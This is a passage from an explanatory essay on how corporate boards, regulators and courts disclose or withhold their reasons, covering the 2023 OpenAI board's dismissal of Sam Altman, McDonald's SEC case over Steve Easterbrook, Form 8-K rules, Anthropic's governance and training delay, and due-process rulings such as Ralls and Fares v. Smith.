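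Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Field, the memo was 52 pages long, and Murati had given Sutskever screenshots and other material. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, though she had wanted him to stay.

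Altman disputed this account, telling the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the misunderstandings, California Insider reported. According to Quartz, he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had offered little justification beyond claiming that he had been less than forthcoming.

The former directors' evidence warrants some caution, because they had lost a fight with Altman and were explaining their own conduct. But Sutskever wrote his memo before the dismissal, so the directors did not invent the accusation afterwards. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, said they also found an accumulation of incidents but no "smoking gun".

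In *OpenAI #12*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and lists many of the alleged incidents. The table gives five of them. The right-hand column lists who could have vouched for each one, as inferred from the summary.

| Allegation | Who could vouch for it |
|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch. | Any director |
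| Altman did not tell the board that he had taken ownership of OpenAI's investment fund. | Any director |
| Altman claimed that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model, when it had approved one. | Toner, who found the discrepancy |
| Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had not said. | Sutskever and McCauley |
| Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review, which the head lawyer denied saying. | Murati and the head lawyer |

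Two of these allegations concern safety reviews, which is hard to reconcile with Saturday's memo and Shear's post. Most likely, the directors objected to what they saw as false statements about the reviews, not to the products themselves. That distinction is reasonable, but employees could not have drawn it. Someone who heard only that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices would not have guessed that a director had caught a discrepancy in Altman's statements about safety approvals.

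### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings in March 2024 but never published WilmerHale's report.

According to the summary, the former board acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". This does not settle whether dismissing him was the better choice, because a board with broad discretion may be free to either dismiss an executive or keep him. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, therefore read too much into the summary by taking it to mean that the board should not have dismissed him.

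WilmerHale also concluded that the board's Friday statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the board had acted because of a loss of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, told reporters that the old one had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). If these findings are right, the directors withheld details but did not give a false reason. The US Supreme Court drew the same distinction in the census case. However, Gerut noted that the summary does not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The public therefore had to rely on the reviewer's word that the reason was genuine, and could not judge whether it justified removing Altman.

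Even that assurance was second-hand, since outsiders had only the committee's summary and could not check whether it reflected the report fairly. The new board had already rehired Altman when its committee hired the lawyers, and it had an interest in closing the matter.

The lawyers criticised the board for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without letting Altman respond to its concerns. The accusation against him drew on many small incidents over several years, which made it hard to answer unless the directors said which ones they meant. If they had told him and let him respond, he might have had a good explanation for some of the incidents, and the directors would have learned which of their examples were weak before they had to defend them.

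### Why the board said so little

The best-supported explanation is that the directors were protecting a source. According to Mowshowitz's summary, much of their information came from Murati, and they felt unable to disclose this. She was still working with Altman's allies, and she could have suffered if he came back. Naming her would also have discouraged other executives from confiding in the board.

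This justified withholding some of the evidence, such as the screenshots and the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo, but not the reason for removing Altman. Any director could have vouched for the allegations about ChatGPT's launch and the investment fund, and Toner could have vouched for the one about GPT-4 approvals. The board could have published a summary like this: "On several occasions the chief executive gave directors false or incomplete information about matters we are responsible for overseeing, including whether products had passed a safety review." That would have exposed only directors who had already voted publicly, and Altman could have answered it.

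The need to protect Murati also could not justify withholding the directors' reasons from her. Mowshowitz writes that the directors asked her to take over without telling her why they had dismissed Altman. Murati's text to Altman suggests that they had told her by Sunday night. Both accounts may be true if the explanation came two days late, after she had begun working for his return.

Legal advice might also have kept the directors quiet, though little of the testimony reported from the trial supports this. Lawyers often advise boards to say as little as possible about a dismissal, because a specific accusation is easier to test in a defamation suit than a vague one. Altman was at least thinking about litigation that weekend, when he texted Murati about the possibility that the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. But attorney-client privilege would not have covered the incidents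 themselves, and if lawyers did advise the directors to avoid specifics, the directors could have weighed the risk of being sued against the risk of losing the company's staff.

The directors also feared how Altman would react. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that they had expected an outside campaign against the decision. This helps explain why they acted fast and told almost nobody in advance, since Altman could have used any warning to rally employees and investors before the vote. It does not explain why they stayed silent after Friday afternoon, when Altman already knew and their silence mostly helped him. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The board had given employees no detailed account of its own.

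### Whether silence caused the reversal

The board may have lost because it would not explain itself. Nadella's testimony is the best evidence for this. He agreed that a lack of candour, the reason the board had given, would justify dismissing a chief executive, but he backed Altman and complained that the directors never told him anything specific. Employees made a similar complaint in their letter. A few concrete examples might have persuaded some of them to wait for an investigation.

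The strongest evidence against this view is the behaviour of the two executives who knew most. Sutskever had compiled the case against Altman, and Murati had supplied much of it, yet both signed the letter asking for his return. Sutskever testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, and Murati said she had feared it would blow up. Neither needed an explanation, so one could not have directly kept them on the board's side. But both feared a mass departure, and the other employees threatening to leave did not know what Sutskever and Murati knew. An explanation might have persuaded enough of those employees to stay to keep the two executives on the board's side.

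Murati could probably have changed this on her own. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". This judgment is harsh, since Murati had not voted for the dismissal and says she did not want it. It also shows that the directors had prepared poorly, because they relied on Murati's support without first making sure that she would defend the decision in public.

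Employees also had a financial motive. Many held stakes in the company, and that November investors were arranging to buy some of those stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse would have cost employees a great deal, whatever Altman had done. This explains why they wanted the crisis over quickly, but it doesn't fully explain why they wanted Altman back, because a trusted successor might also have preserved the company's value. Some employees may have thought Altman was the most likely to make them rich, and a list of misleading statements to directors might not have changed their minds.

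Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable because employees could move to a new Microsoft subsidiary under the same leaders. The offer cannot have started the revolt, because Altman's supporters were campaigning for him before Nadella announced it. Microsoft would also have had reasons to make the offer even if the board had explained the removal. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining a rival ("We wanted to hang on to the band"), according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

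Poor preparation may explain more than any of these. During the crisis, MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, listed several failures unrelated to the content of the explanation. The board was small and fairly inexperienced, excluded its own chair, surprised its largest investors, and announced the decision on a Friday afternoon, when employees had little chance to discuss it. It then changed interim chief executives within three days. Better-prepared directors would have called Nadella first, settled on a successor who supported them, and had a written explanation ready, so the board's silence was partly a result of poor preparation.

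The board's silence probably made the reversal more likely, because it gave neutral employees and Microsoft little reason to side with the board. But a good explanation on Friday might well have failed too, given that Altman's best-informed critics were already changing sides and a well-funded employer was ready to hire everyone. By Monday, an explanation would almost certainly have come too late.

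### What OpenAI's safety committee may halt, and whom it must tell

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its subsidiary as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to object. Several of the conditions concern the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee.

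The terms that California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI confirm that the committee may order measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When members decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee also has an effective right of approval over the subsidiary's safety and security actions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the subsidiary's board, but he may attend all its meetings and must receive any safety information its directors get.

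The committee's power to halt a model that is within the published thresholds is a sensible precaution, because thresholds can miss a danger nobody thought of. Outsiders would most need an explanation when the committee uses this power, because there is no exceeded threshold to show them roughly why it stopped the model.

The California terms contain no duty to explain such a decision, either to the company or to the public. They do not even expressly require the committee to tell the attorney general that it has halted a release. OpenAI's main duties to share information are these:

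- The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
- It must give at least 21 days' written notice, with all material facts, before consenting to certain structural changes, such as a change of control or of the subsidiary's mission.
- Members of another board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior members of the subsidiary every quarter. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations for these meetings.
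- The subsidiary must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year.

An attorney general who heard about a halt could ask for the reasons at one of the meetings, and OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse. Someone in government could then assess the decision with knowledge of the reasons, but only after it was made and only if the attorney general thought to ask.

*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists conditions similar to California's. They include the same power to halt releases and no duty to give reasons for using it. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The phrase more naturally refers to changes in the company's rules and structure, but a future board might have to consider whether it covers dismissing the chief executive.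 Neither state's terms would clearly have required the directors of 2023 to say more than they did.

The overlap between the two boards makes complete secrecy within the company unlikely. In May 2026, the nonprofit's board had the same members as the subsidiary's, plus Kolter, according to Courthouse News. Directors who approved a halt in one role would therefore know the reasons for it in the other. This helps the subsidiary's directors understand a decision but makes them poor independent reviewers of it. Employees and customers would still depend on whatever the committee chose to tell them.

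The committee may have stricter rules of its own. Its powers come partly from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the reorganisation, points out that the resolution is not public. So outsiders cannot check whether it requires the committee to put its reasons in writing.

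## McDonald's and Steve Easterbrook: what listed companies must disclose

Unlike OpenAI, McDonald's was a listed company, so it had to follow disclosure rules when it dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019. It gave a more specific reason than OpenAI's board later did, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, found that the company had left out information shareholders were entitled to.

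### A dismissal "without cause"

McDonald's announced on 3 November 2019 that Easterbrook had broken company policy and shown poor judgment by having a consensual relationship with an employee. McDonald's did not identify the employee, but this gist was enough for investors to know that the problem was not the company's accounts or sales. The shares fell by about 3% the next day.

The board also had to classify the dismissal, which determined how much pay Easterbrook would keep. An executive dismissed for cause would forfeit a large amount of share-based pay. McDonald's had just found that Easterbrook had violated its policy, but it signed a separation agreement that treated his dismissal as "without cause". The SEC (2023) valued the agreement at more than $40 million.

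In July 2020 McDonald's discovered that Easterbrook had had improper relationships with other employees, which he had not disclosed before he left. It sued him the next month, and in December 2021 he settled by returning cash and shares then worth about $105 million. The SEC announced its findings in January 2023. McDonald's and Easterbrook neither admitted nor denied them.

| Party | Finding | Consequence |
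|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook | He knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that hiding the other relationships would affect what McDonald's told investors about his departure and pay. This was fraud. | $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban from serving as an officer or director |
| McDonald's | It did not tell shareholders that it had used its discretion to treat the dismissal as without cause. | An order not to repeat the violation. The SEC imposed no penalty because the company had cooperated and recovered the money. |

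*SEC Charges McDonald's and Former CEO* (Bell, Berger and colleagues, 2023) explains that the charge against McDonald's concerned its proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before they vote. According to NYU Law's record of the case, the statement reported that Easterbrook was terminated "without cause" and listed the equity he would keep. McDonald's did not disclose that it had chosen to terminate him without cause, or that he would have lost some of that equity if it had fired him for cause.

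SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from the charge against McDonald's, arguing that it rested on a new reading of the rules on executive pay. They had a point, since a careful reader could have noticed that Easterbrook had broken company policy but was dismissed without cause. But shareholders vote on directors and on executive pay, and they could hardly judge the board's decision without knowing that it had chosen to treat him generously.

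The board believed the reason it gave for dismissing Easterbrook, and the SEC did not fault it for withholding the employee's name. McDonald's got into trouble over a separate decision about money, for which it gave no reason. An AI company could make the same mistake if it dismissed an executive for misleading its safety committee but quietly let the executive keep a large amount of stock.

### Silence and half-truths

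US securities law imposes no general duty on companies to tell investors everything they would like to know. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that silence is not misleading "absent a duty to disclose". It applied this principle in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), distinguishing pure omissions from half-truths. If a child eats a whole cake, saying nothing about it is a pure omission, and admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, forbids lies and half-truths about facts that matter to investors, but not pure omissions.

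Suppose a listed AI company dismisses its chief executive for hiding failed safety tests. The company is allowed to announce only that he has left. Saying that he left to spend more time with his family would be a lie, and saying that the directors wanted "a leader with more experience of large organisations" would be a half-truth if that was true but only a minor consideration. The rule gives lawyers a reason to recommend very short announcements, because each additional sentence might mislead somebody.

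Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets a company's bylaws or board set the terms on which officers serve. Typical bylaws let the board remove an officer at any time, with or without cause. The officer's contract may entitle him to severance pay, but the board generally owes him no explanation.

Delaware directors must be honest with shareholders. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), shareholders accused the directors of Mercury Finance, a lender, of overstating its earnings for years, and said the company had lost nearly all of its roughly $2 billion value as a result. A lower court dismissed the case because the directors had not asked shareholders to vote on anything. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information breach their duty even when no vote is pending. It agreed that the complaint was defective but let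 the shareholders rewrite it. When directors ask for a vote, they must also disclose all the important information they have.

A board can therefore legally dismiss a chief executive while saying almost nothing about it. It loses much of that freedom if it asks shareholders to approve something connected with the dismissal.

### Executives and directors on Form 8-K

Listed companies report major events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. Item 5.02, which covers departures, requires much more explanation when a director resigns in protest than when a board removes a chief executive.

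| | Chief executive removed from office | Director who resigns over a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None required | A brief description of the disagreement that the company believes caused the resignation |
| Other facts | The date | The date and the director's committee posts |
| The person's own account | No provision | The company must file any letter the director wrote about the circumstances. It must also show the director its description and file any reply. |

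The disagreement must concern the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer must know of it. The same duties apply when shareholders remove a director for cause. If a director leaves for any other reason, the company reports only the departure and its date.

The difference makes sense if directors represent shareholders. Shareholders elect them to supervise management, so a director who quits in protest may be warning of something that shareholders need to know. A chief executive answers to the board, which is supposed to judge the executive on shareholders' behalf. But shareholders then learn very little about one of the board's most important decisions. Even in its vague statement about Altman, OpenAI disclosed more than Item 5.02 would have required.

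The director's right of reply is the more useful part for an oversight body to copy. It gives the public two accounts of the dispute, and a company is less likely to publish a misleading description if the director can answer it in the same public file. But the disclosure duty is easy to avoid, because a director who wants to leave quietly can cite other commitments.

### When the Attorney General can delay disclosure

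The same form has a procedure for information that is dangerous to publish. Since December 2023, its Item 1.05 has required most listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but may omit technical details that would hamper its response. It may delay the report only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose "a substantial risk to national security or public safety" and notifies the SEC in writing.

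The Attorney General can approve three periods of delay:

- up to 30 days at first
- up to 30 more if the risk continues
- up to 60 more in extraordinary circumstances, on grounds of national security only

After those 120 days, the company needs a special exemption from the SEC.

Companies have used the procedure at least twice. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied records of calls and texts from nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. F5, which makes networking equipment, learned in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had stolen source code and information about unfixed security flaws. It disclosed the theft in October, 67 days after learning of it. Earlier disclosure might have encouraged other attackers to look for the same flaws before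 customers could install fixes.

This is a better way to allow secrecy than letting the company decide, because a company nearly always has a selfish reason to hide a breach. Someone outside the company must agree to the delay, and the public eventually learns what happened. But the Attorney General does not have to publish any reasons, and a friendly one could agree to a delay as a favour to a company, though only for a few months.

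Item 1.05 doesn't cover dismissals or decisions to stop a model. A company that removes its chief executive for a secret reason must still report the removal on time, but it doesn't have to give the reason, so it needs no permission to withhold it. A separate SEC rule keeps classified information out of public filings.

### How often companies explain a departure

Companies often use their freedom to say little. In *A Database of CEO Turnover and Dismissal in S&P 1500 Firms* (2021), Gentry and colleagues classified why chief executives left 1,500 listed US companies between 2000 and 2018. They judged about one departure in five to be a dismissal, whether for poor performance or for misconduct and legal trouble, and found that retirements were far more common.

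The true share of forced departures is probably higher. *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2021) estimates that 38% to 55% of chief executives who left would have stayed if their companies had done well. The two studies cover different companies and years, and someone whose company is struggling may choose to retire without being pushed. Still, the gap suggests that boards often describe a departure under pressure as a retirement.

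Investors try to work out for themselves why an executive left. *Retired or Fired?* (2017), by Ian Gow, David Larcker and Brian Tayan, discusses a "push-out score" from the research firm exechange, which rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that an executive was forced out. The clues include the executive's age, the notice period, the recent share price and the wording of the announcement. A 52-year-old who leaves at a day's notice after a bad year, with no successor ready, will score high even if the company says he is retiring. Companies that say nothing therefore leave investors to guess, and a chief executive who left for family reasons may look as if he was fired.

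Silence doesn't reliably end a scandal either. In *Scoundrels in the C-Suite* (2016), Larcker and Tayan studied 38 publicly reported cases of misbehaviour by chief executives between 2000 and 2015. The executive lost the job in 58% of them, and the press kept mentioning the incidents for an average of almost five years. The sample excludes misbehaviour that boards successfully hid, so it can't show how often hiding it works.

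Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg (2005) found that share prices fluctuated more after a chief executive left, even voluntarily, and that the increase was larger after a forced departure. A rise or fall in the price is harder to interpret, because investors can learn from a dismissal both that the company has a problem and that the board is dealing with it. None of these studies isolates the effect of giving a reason. A fair test would compare similar dismissals that some boards explained and others did not, but boards tend to explain the ones that are easiest to defend.

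### If Anthropic's directors removed its chief executive

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares, describes two special shares. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

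The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In October it had four trustees and an empty fifth seat. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and that their chair was Neil Shah, the head of a global health charity.

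The trustees cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because that is the board's job. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the registration statement denies trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

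Even the board might have trouble removing Amodei. Before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If both are still true, the trust's three directors could vote to remove him, the other three could vote to keep him, and he could break the tie in his own favor. A court might well object, but the trustees could avoid the problem by filling the seat first.

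Suppose four directors did remove him because they believed he had hidden the results of a safety test. The company would have these duties:

1. Within four business days, it would report that he was no longer chief executive and give the date. It would not have to mention the safety test.
2. It would name his successor and describe the successor's pay, along with any important severance terms.
3. In a later proxy statement, it would explain his severance. If the directors had chosen to treat the dismissal as without cause, they would have to disclose that choice.
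4. If it volunteered a reason, the reason could not be false or misleadingly incomplete.

The directors also could not give their reasons privately to a few investors. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that shares important information with investors likely to trade on it must generally publish it too, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. OpenAI's critics thought its directors should have telephoned Microsoft before dismissing Altman. A listed company's directors could make such a call if the investor first agreed to confidentiality.

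Amodei could force the company to say more. He is a director as well as chief executive, and the trust's directors could not remove him from the board, because directors in Delaware cannot remove one another. If he was dismissed as chief executive and then resigned from the board over a disagreement about safety policy, Item 5.02 would require the company to describe the disagreement and publish any letter he had written about it. He would therefore have more control than the board over whether and when the public learned why he was dismissed.

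The directors would also have a practical motive to explain themselves to employees, though the law would not require it. Employees hold a class of shares that carries votes on only a few matters, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees could apparently help to defeat the trust by voting, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's employees did to get their chief executive back.

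The trust can disclose even less than the company. Its governing agreement is not public, and loops writes that the trust has no duty to make public filings. If trustees replaced a director who had refused to vote against Amodei, Anthropic would have to report the change, but would have to explain it only if the director had been removed for cause or had resigned over a disagreement. The trustees should at least know more than the public. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the original design entitled them to advance notice of certain key company actions.

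It is less clear who may stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) says that the filing shows who can pause a release, but Stokel-Walker found that the filing did not make clear who has the final say. He quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. Form 8-K has no item for stopping a model, so Anthropic could often stop one without announcing it, although it would have to discuss any important effect on its business in its regular reports.

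### Anthropic's training delay

Eleven days after Anthropic listed, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

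*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph about the training delay. Amodei says the delay is for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. He also says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, nor any "credible concern that such an incident had occurred".

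This is more than securities law would normally require, and it became public during the delay. The explanation is also believable because the company gives something up by delaying. Amodei points out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety work. A company that only wanted publicity would probably choose a smaller sacrifice, although a reputation for caution has commercial value too.

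The paragraph on the delay leaves out several things:

- **The standard.** Amodei says Anthropic now requires "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", but does not say what the standard is.
- **The shortfall.** Readers don't learn which tests or defences fell short, or by how much.
- **The decision-maker.** "We" could mean Amodei, his executives, the board or its safety committee. The trust's role, if it had one, is unstated.
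- **The date of the decision.** Amodei says only that it was recent.
- **The condition for starting.** "At least six weeks" sets a minimum, but the public cannot tell what would justify a seventh week.

Anthropic has a good reason to be vague about security. A list of weak defences would help anyone who wanted to steal the model, and even a general admission that a foreign intelligence service could get in might invite an attempt. That reason applies much less to alignment. The company could probably name the tests its next model must pass, and the score it needs, without helping anyone misuse the model. Saying who made the decision isn't dangerous either.

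The date of the decision matters because Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. Buyers might have wanted to know that the next model would be late, particularly since Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Executives may have made the decision after the sale, or investors may have considered a six-week delay unimportant to a company of that size. But Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", so giving the date would have been worthwhile.

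Amodei's denial of any incident is the most specific part of the explanation, and the riskiest for the company if it is wrong. If thieves had copied the model's weights and the theft was material, Anthropic could have asked the Attorney General for permission to delay reporting it. That permission would have allowed the company to stay silent, but a false denial could still expose it to a fraud claim. The denial also makes it harder to stay silent in future, because if Anthropic announces another delay without ruling out an incident, many readers will assume there has been one.

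## Ralls, Hesai and DJI: what US agencies must reveal when evidence is classified

Company boards in the United States can often withhold their reasons from the people they dismiss. Federal officials have less freedom to do this when they take away property or a legal right, because the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires "due process of law". Courts usually take this to mean notice and some kind of hearing before the loss becomes final. The requirement binds the President as well as agencies, so it covers decisions that the Administrative Procedure Act does not.

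Classified evidence makes such a hearing difficult. The government often submits it as judge-only evidence ("ex parte and in camera"), which the court sees but the other party does not. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, has developed a compromise since 2001. Officials must normally disclose the unclassified part of their evidence before they decide, but they may keep the classified part secret.

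### An order to sell four wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. Ralls's two Chinese owners were executives at Sany, a Chinese manufacturer whose turbines Ralls wanted to install. One site was inside the US Navy's restricted airspace and bombing zone, and the others were within seven miles of it. Other foreign-owned turbines already stood near the zone, so location alone did not explain why the government later objected to the purchase.

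The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials under the Treasury Secretary, reviewed the purchase. Ralls sent the committee a 25-page notice, answered its questions and gave a presentation, but says it never learned what the committee was worried about. The committee ordered Ralls to stop building. In September President Obama ordered the company to sell the wind farms within ninety days. His order cited "credible evidence" that Ralls might threaten national security but did not describe the evidence.

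The law barred courts from reviewing the President's finding, so Ralls could not ask a judge to rule that its turbines were harmless. It argued instead that officials had never given it a fair chance to persuade them. A district judge dismissed this claim, partly because Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the President might object. The appeals court reversed that decision in the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). It held that before losing its property, worth about $6 million, Ralls was entitled to:

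1. notice of the official action
2. access to the unclassified evidence behind it
3. an opportunity to rebut that evidence

The presentation and the 25-page notice were no substitute, because Ralls had not been able to "tailor its submission" to the committee's concerns. A company that doesn't know what those concerns are may spend its whole presentation on the wrong issue. If the committee feared that tall turbines would obstruct low-flying aircraft, for example, Ralls could have offered to move them. If it feared that Sany's technicians would watch the aircraft, Ralls could have offered to hire American technicians.

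The government's lawyer said that officials had relied on both classified and unclassified evidence. The classified evidence stayed secret, and the D.C. Circuit said that the President did not have to reveal his thinking on sensitive questions. The court said that a fair procedure at the committee stage would be enough.

The case then returned to the district court, where the judge ordered the committee to hand over its unclassified evidence and findings, let Ralls reply in writing, and send the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. On 21 November 2014 the committee produced 3,487 pages and claimed executive privilege, which protects some internal deliberations, over parts of only two documents. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the order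 to sell still remained in force.

In November 2015, Ralls and the government agreed to drop the litigation (Welitzkin 2015, *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*). The committee let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor, according to Martin (2015, *CFIUS*). Ralls said it could use Sany turbines in its other US projects, but the settlement terms were not public (North American Windpower, *Wind Developer Ralls Corp. vs. U.S. Government*). Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that the government wanted to avoid a ruling on whether the committee could issue binding orders of its own. It is therefore hard to tell whether anything Ralls wrote in reply changed an official's mind.

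The Ralls decision would probably protect an American AI company if an agency ordered it to withdraw a model already on sale, because the court counted contracts and permits as property. A company still waiting to release a model might have a weaker claim. Ralls had completed its purchase before the committee intervened, but many companies under review have no binding deal yet, according to Mondaq.

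### The terrorist-designation cases

The court took its rule from terrorism cases. In 1999 the State Department designated the National Council of Resistance of Iran as an alias of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group already on its list of foreign terrorist organisations. A designation freezes a group's US bank accounts, bars its representatives from the country and makes it a crime to give the group material support. The statute gave the groups no notice or chance to comment on the evidence, which could include hearsay and press reports.

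In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the government argued that national security justified telling the groups nothing until afterwards. The D.C. Circuit replied that this confused what officials must disclose with when they must disclose it. Secrecy was a reason to withhold classified evidence, but it did not explain why the groups had to wait for unclassified evidence that the government would have to file publicly in court anyway.

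The judges sketched a notice the department could have sent, which would tell a group that the department was considering designating it, summarise the unclassified record, mention that there was also classified evidence, and invite a reply. They could not see how such a letter would harm foreign policy. An agency may still act first and give notice later if it shows a "particularized need". In 1988, for example, the court had upheld the closure of a foreign mission without a prior hearing.

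The National Council qualified for this protection because it had an office in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. Foreign organisations with no property or presence in the United States have no due process rights there. A foreign AI developer that only posted its model online could be in that position.

The court left the designation in place while the department reconsidered. The department kept the People's Mojahedin on its list, and the D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld the new decision.

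In 2008 the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran asked the State Department to remove it from the list of foreign terrorist organizations, saying it had renounced violence in 2001 and handed its weapons in Iraq to US forces in 2003. The department refused, and only then gave the group a heavily redacted 20-page summary of its evidence. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010) that the department had provided the summary too late.

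The department had declassified two more batches of evidence during the lawsuit. One batch included a claim that the group had trained women to carry out suicide attacks. The group called this implausible, but by then it could make that argument only to judges, and judges do not decide which intelligence reports to believe. Another report, about possible attacks in Baghdad, contained a caveat that its ultimate sources and their motives were unknown. The court told the department to state which sources it found credible and which part of the legal test their information supported.

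The government also argued that the lack of notice was harmless because the "heart" of its decision was classified. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, noting that a convincing response to the unclassified evidence might also change how officials saw the classified evidence. For example, if a group proves that an informant lied about a public meeting, officials may doubt the informant's classified reports.

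The judges left open whether a designation could stand if it relied critically on classified evidence that the group never saw, a question none of their earlier cases had decided. Judge Karen Henderson wrote separately that precedent already allowed this. She later wrote the *Ralls* opinion, which states that due process does not require disclosing classified evidence. But officials in that case had also relied on unclassified evidence, so the court still did not have to decide what happens when the classified evidence is essential.

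### Summaries in place of evidence

Officials can sometimes describe evidence that they cannot hand over. In May 2016 the US Treasury designated the Panamanian businessman Abdul Waked Fares, his son and their duty-free company as drug traffickers, which froze their US assets. When they asked for the evidence, they received an almost entirely redacted file. The day after they sued, the Treasury gave them a two-paragraph summary, and two months later it gave them a longer one.

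The summaries alleged that couriers had delivered drug money to the company's shops at airports in Panama City and Guatemala City, and that the shops had disguised it with false invoices. They also named two property developments, a bank and a client. In *Fares v. Smith* (2018), the D.C. Circuit accepted the summaries as a substitute for the evidence. A good summary of this kind covers the "who", "what", "when" and "where" of the allegations. These summaries were specific enough that the businessmen had already sent the Treasury an independent audit of transactions at some of the shops.

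The judges were uneasy about the practice, however. They wrote that the risk of a mistake is "especially high" when the government freezes assets on redacted evidence. The Treasury won largely because the businessmen had insisted that it either reveal the evidence or remove them from the list. They had not tried several more modest requests:

- They could have disputed how much the Treasury had redacted.
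- They could have made the head of the agency formally claim privilege and justify it in detail.
- They could have asked the judge to read the whole file in private.
- They could have asked for a security-cleared lawyer to read it on their behalf.

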